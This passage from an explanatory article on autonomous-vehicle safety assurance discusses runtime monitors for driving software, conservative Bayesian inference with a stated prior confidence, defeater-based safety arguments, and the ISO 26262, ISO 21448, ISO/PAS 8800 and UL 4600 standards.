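| Share of all dangerous approaches that the monitor catches | 99.4% | 83% |
| Dangerous approaches that the monitor misses, per million miles | 0.6 | 2.5 |

The new version creates 85% fewer dangerous situations, yet about four times as many get past the monitor. An assessor who multiplied the new version's rate of dangerous situations by the monitor's old miss rate would expect 0.09 missed situations per million miles instead of 2.5. Retraining can unintentionally shift the mix of errors like this, so the developer would have to test the monitor again with each version of the driving software. For rare and dangerous errors, that test has the same mileage problem as testing the car.

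The monitor may also depend on the network it is supposed to check. In Salako and Muhammad's example, the monitor's inputs include the objects that the car is tracking. If the learned perception system misses a pedestrian, those inputs will not include the pedestrian, and even a flawless monitor will let the car proceed. Separate sensors with simple processing, such as a laser scanner that measures distances, can avoid this dependence, but they make it harder to tell a pedestrian from a plastic bag. A monitor that brakes for both will annoy passengers and may cause rear-end collisions.

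Zhao and colleagues mention another arrangement for classifiers, in which a simpler and more easily verified classifier takes over whenever the main one reports low confidence. This helps with low-confidence inputs, but not with those the main classifier gets wrong while reporting high confidence, and the rate of such errors is what an assessor would need to know.

### Does the method expose the gap or conceal it?

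Supporters of CBI can accept most of these difficulties and still defend the method. Bishop and colleagues argue that nobody would put a system on the road, even on a small scale, without some confidence that it is reasonably safe. On this view, every decision to deploy already implies a prior confidence θ, and CBI only requires people to state it. A company that claims parity with human drivers at 95% confidence after 10 million fatality-free miles has implicitly claimed a prior confidence of at least 94.5%, and a regulator can ask for the evidence behind it.

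Zhao and colleagues add that judging how much confidence a claim deserves is a problem for every decision based on a safety case, even if the assessor never writes down a number. Leaving θ out would not strengthen the argument. The calculation also shows when more driving would help and when better evidence about the system would help more.

The weakness of this defence is that a stated θ is easy to adjust. A company that knows how many miles it can afford to drive can look up the θ it needs and then find an expert willing to support it. The worst-case prior does not protect against this, and the word "conservative" may make the final figure look more trustworthy than it is. Koopman's objection to expanding fleets based on such beliefs is strongest where nobody has checked θ independently.

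Bloomfield and colleagues have written templates for safety arguments that make this harder to abuse. Assessors must write down "defeaters", reasons why a claim might be false or why the evidence might not support it. Examples include a hazard that the analysis missed, tests with too little coverage, and personal bias. The assessors then either answer each defeater with further evidence or lower their confidence in the claim. The researchers tried parts of the templates in two workshops with people from the British defence ministry and outside experts from the United States and Germany.

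With 10 million clean miles, the road-testing claim requires θ to be at least 94.5%, which leaves 5.5 percentage points of doubt for everything that could be wrong with the prior evidence. If an assessor has five separate concerns, such as the realism of the simulator, missing hazards, the monitor's sensors, the verification tool and the choice of data, then in the worst case the doubts add up, so they can average no more than 1.1% each. A 5% doubt about the simulator alone would use up nearly all of the 5.5 points.

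Adding doubts is only one way to combine them. Bloomfield and colleagues describe calculating confidence from such doubts as a research topic, and expect many assessments to remain qualitative, with a judgement that every important defeater has a satisfactory answer. An assessor who wants to use CBI still has to turn that judgement into a probability.

### What the standards ask for

ISO 26262, the basic car safety standard, covers hazards that arise when electrical or electronic parts malfunction. As Salako and Muhammad explain, developers rate each hazardous event by how severe it could be, how often the situation arises and how easily people could control it. The rating sets how rigorous the development and checking must be, but it does not give the probability that software built with that rigour achieves a given failure rate.

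A learned component can be dangerous even when every part works as designed, for example when a neural network processing camera images mistakes a trailer for the sky. A separate standard, ISO 21448, addresses risks from such insufficiencies in the intended function. It calls for design measures, verification and validation, and activities that continue while the vehicle is in use.

ISO/PAS 8800 tailors and extends these two standards for components that use artificial intelligence, and gives developers a framework for arguing convincingly that such a component is safe. The American standard UL 4600 covers the whole autonomous vehicle and provides a structure for examining the evidence behind its safety case. Bloomfield and colleagues cite it as an example of the trend towards standards that set high-level objectives without prescribing exactly how to meet them. This approach suits a technology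 whose methods are still changing, but it leaves developers to decide what evidence is enough.

Under UL 4600, the safety case should also change as operating experience accumulates, according to Bishop and colleagues. Such a safety case could work with CBI by supplying the reasons for θ. Independent reviewers would look for defeaters, and the assessor would use the driving record to update the result. After a surprising incident, the assessor would revisit the reasons for θ as well as the formula.

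None of the four standards, as described, gives a rule for converting a completed safety case into a probability, so two competent assessors could read the same case and choose 70% and 90%. In the running example, the first assessor would require 194 million fatality-free miles and the second 69 million.
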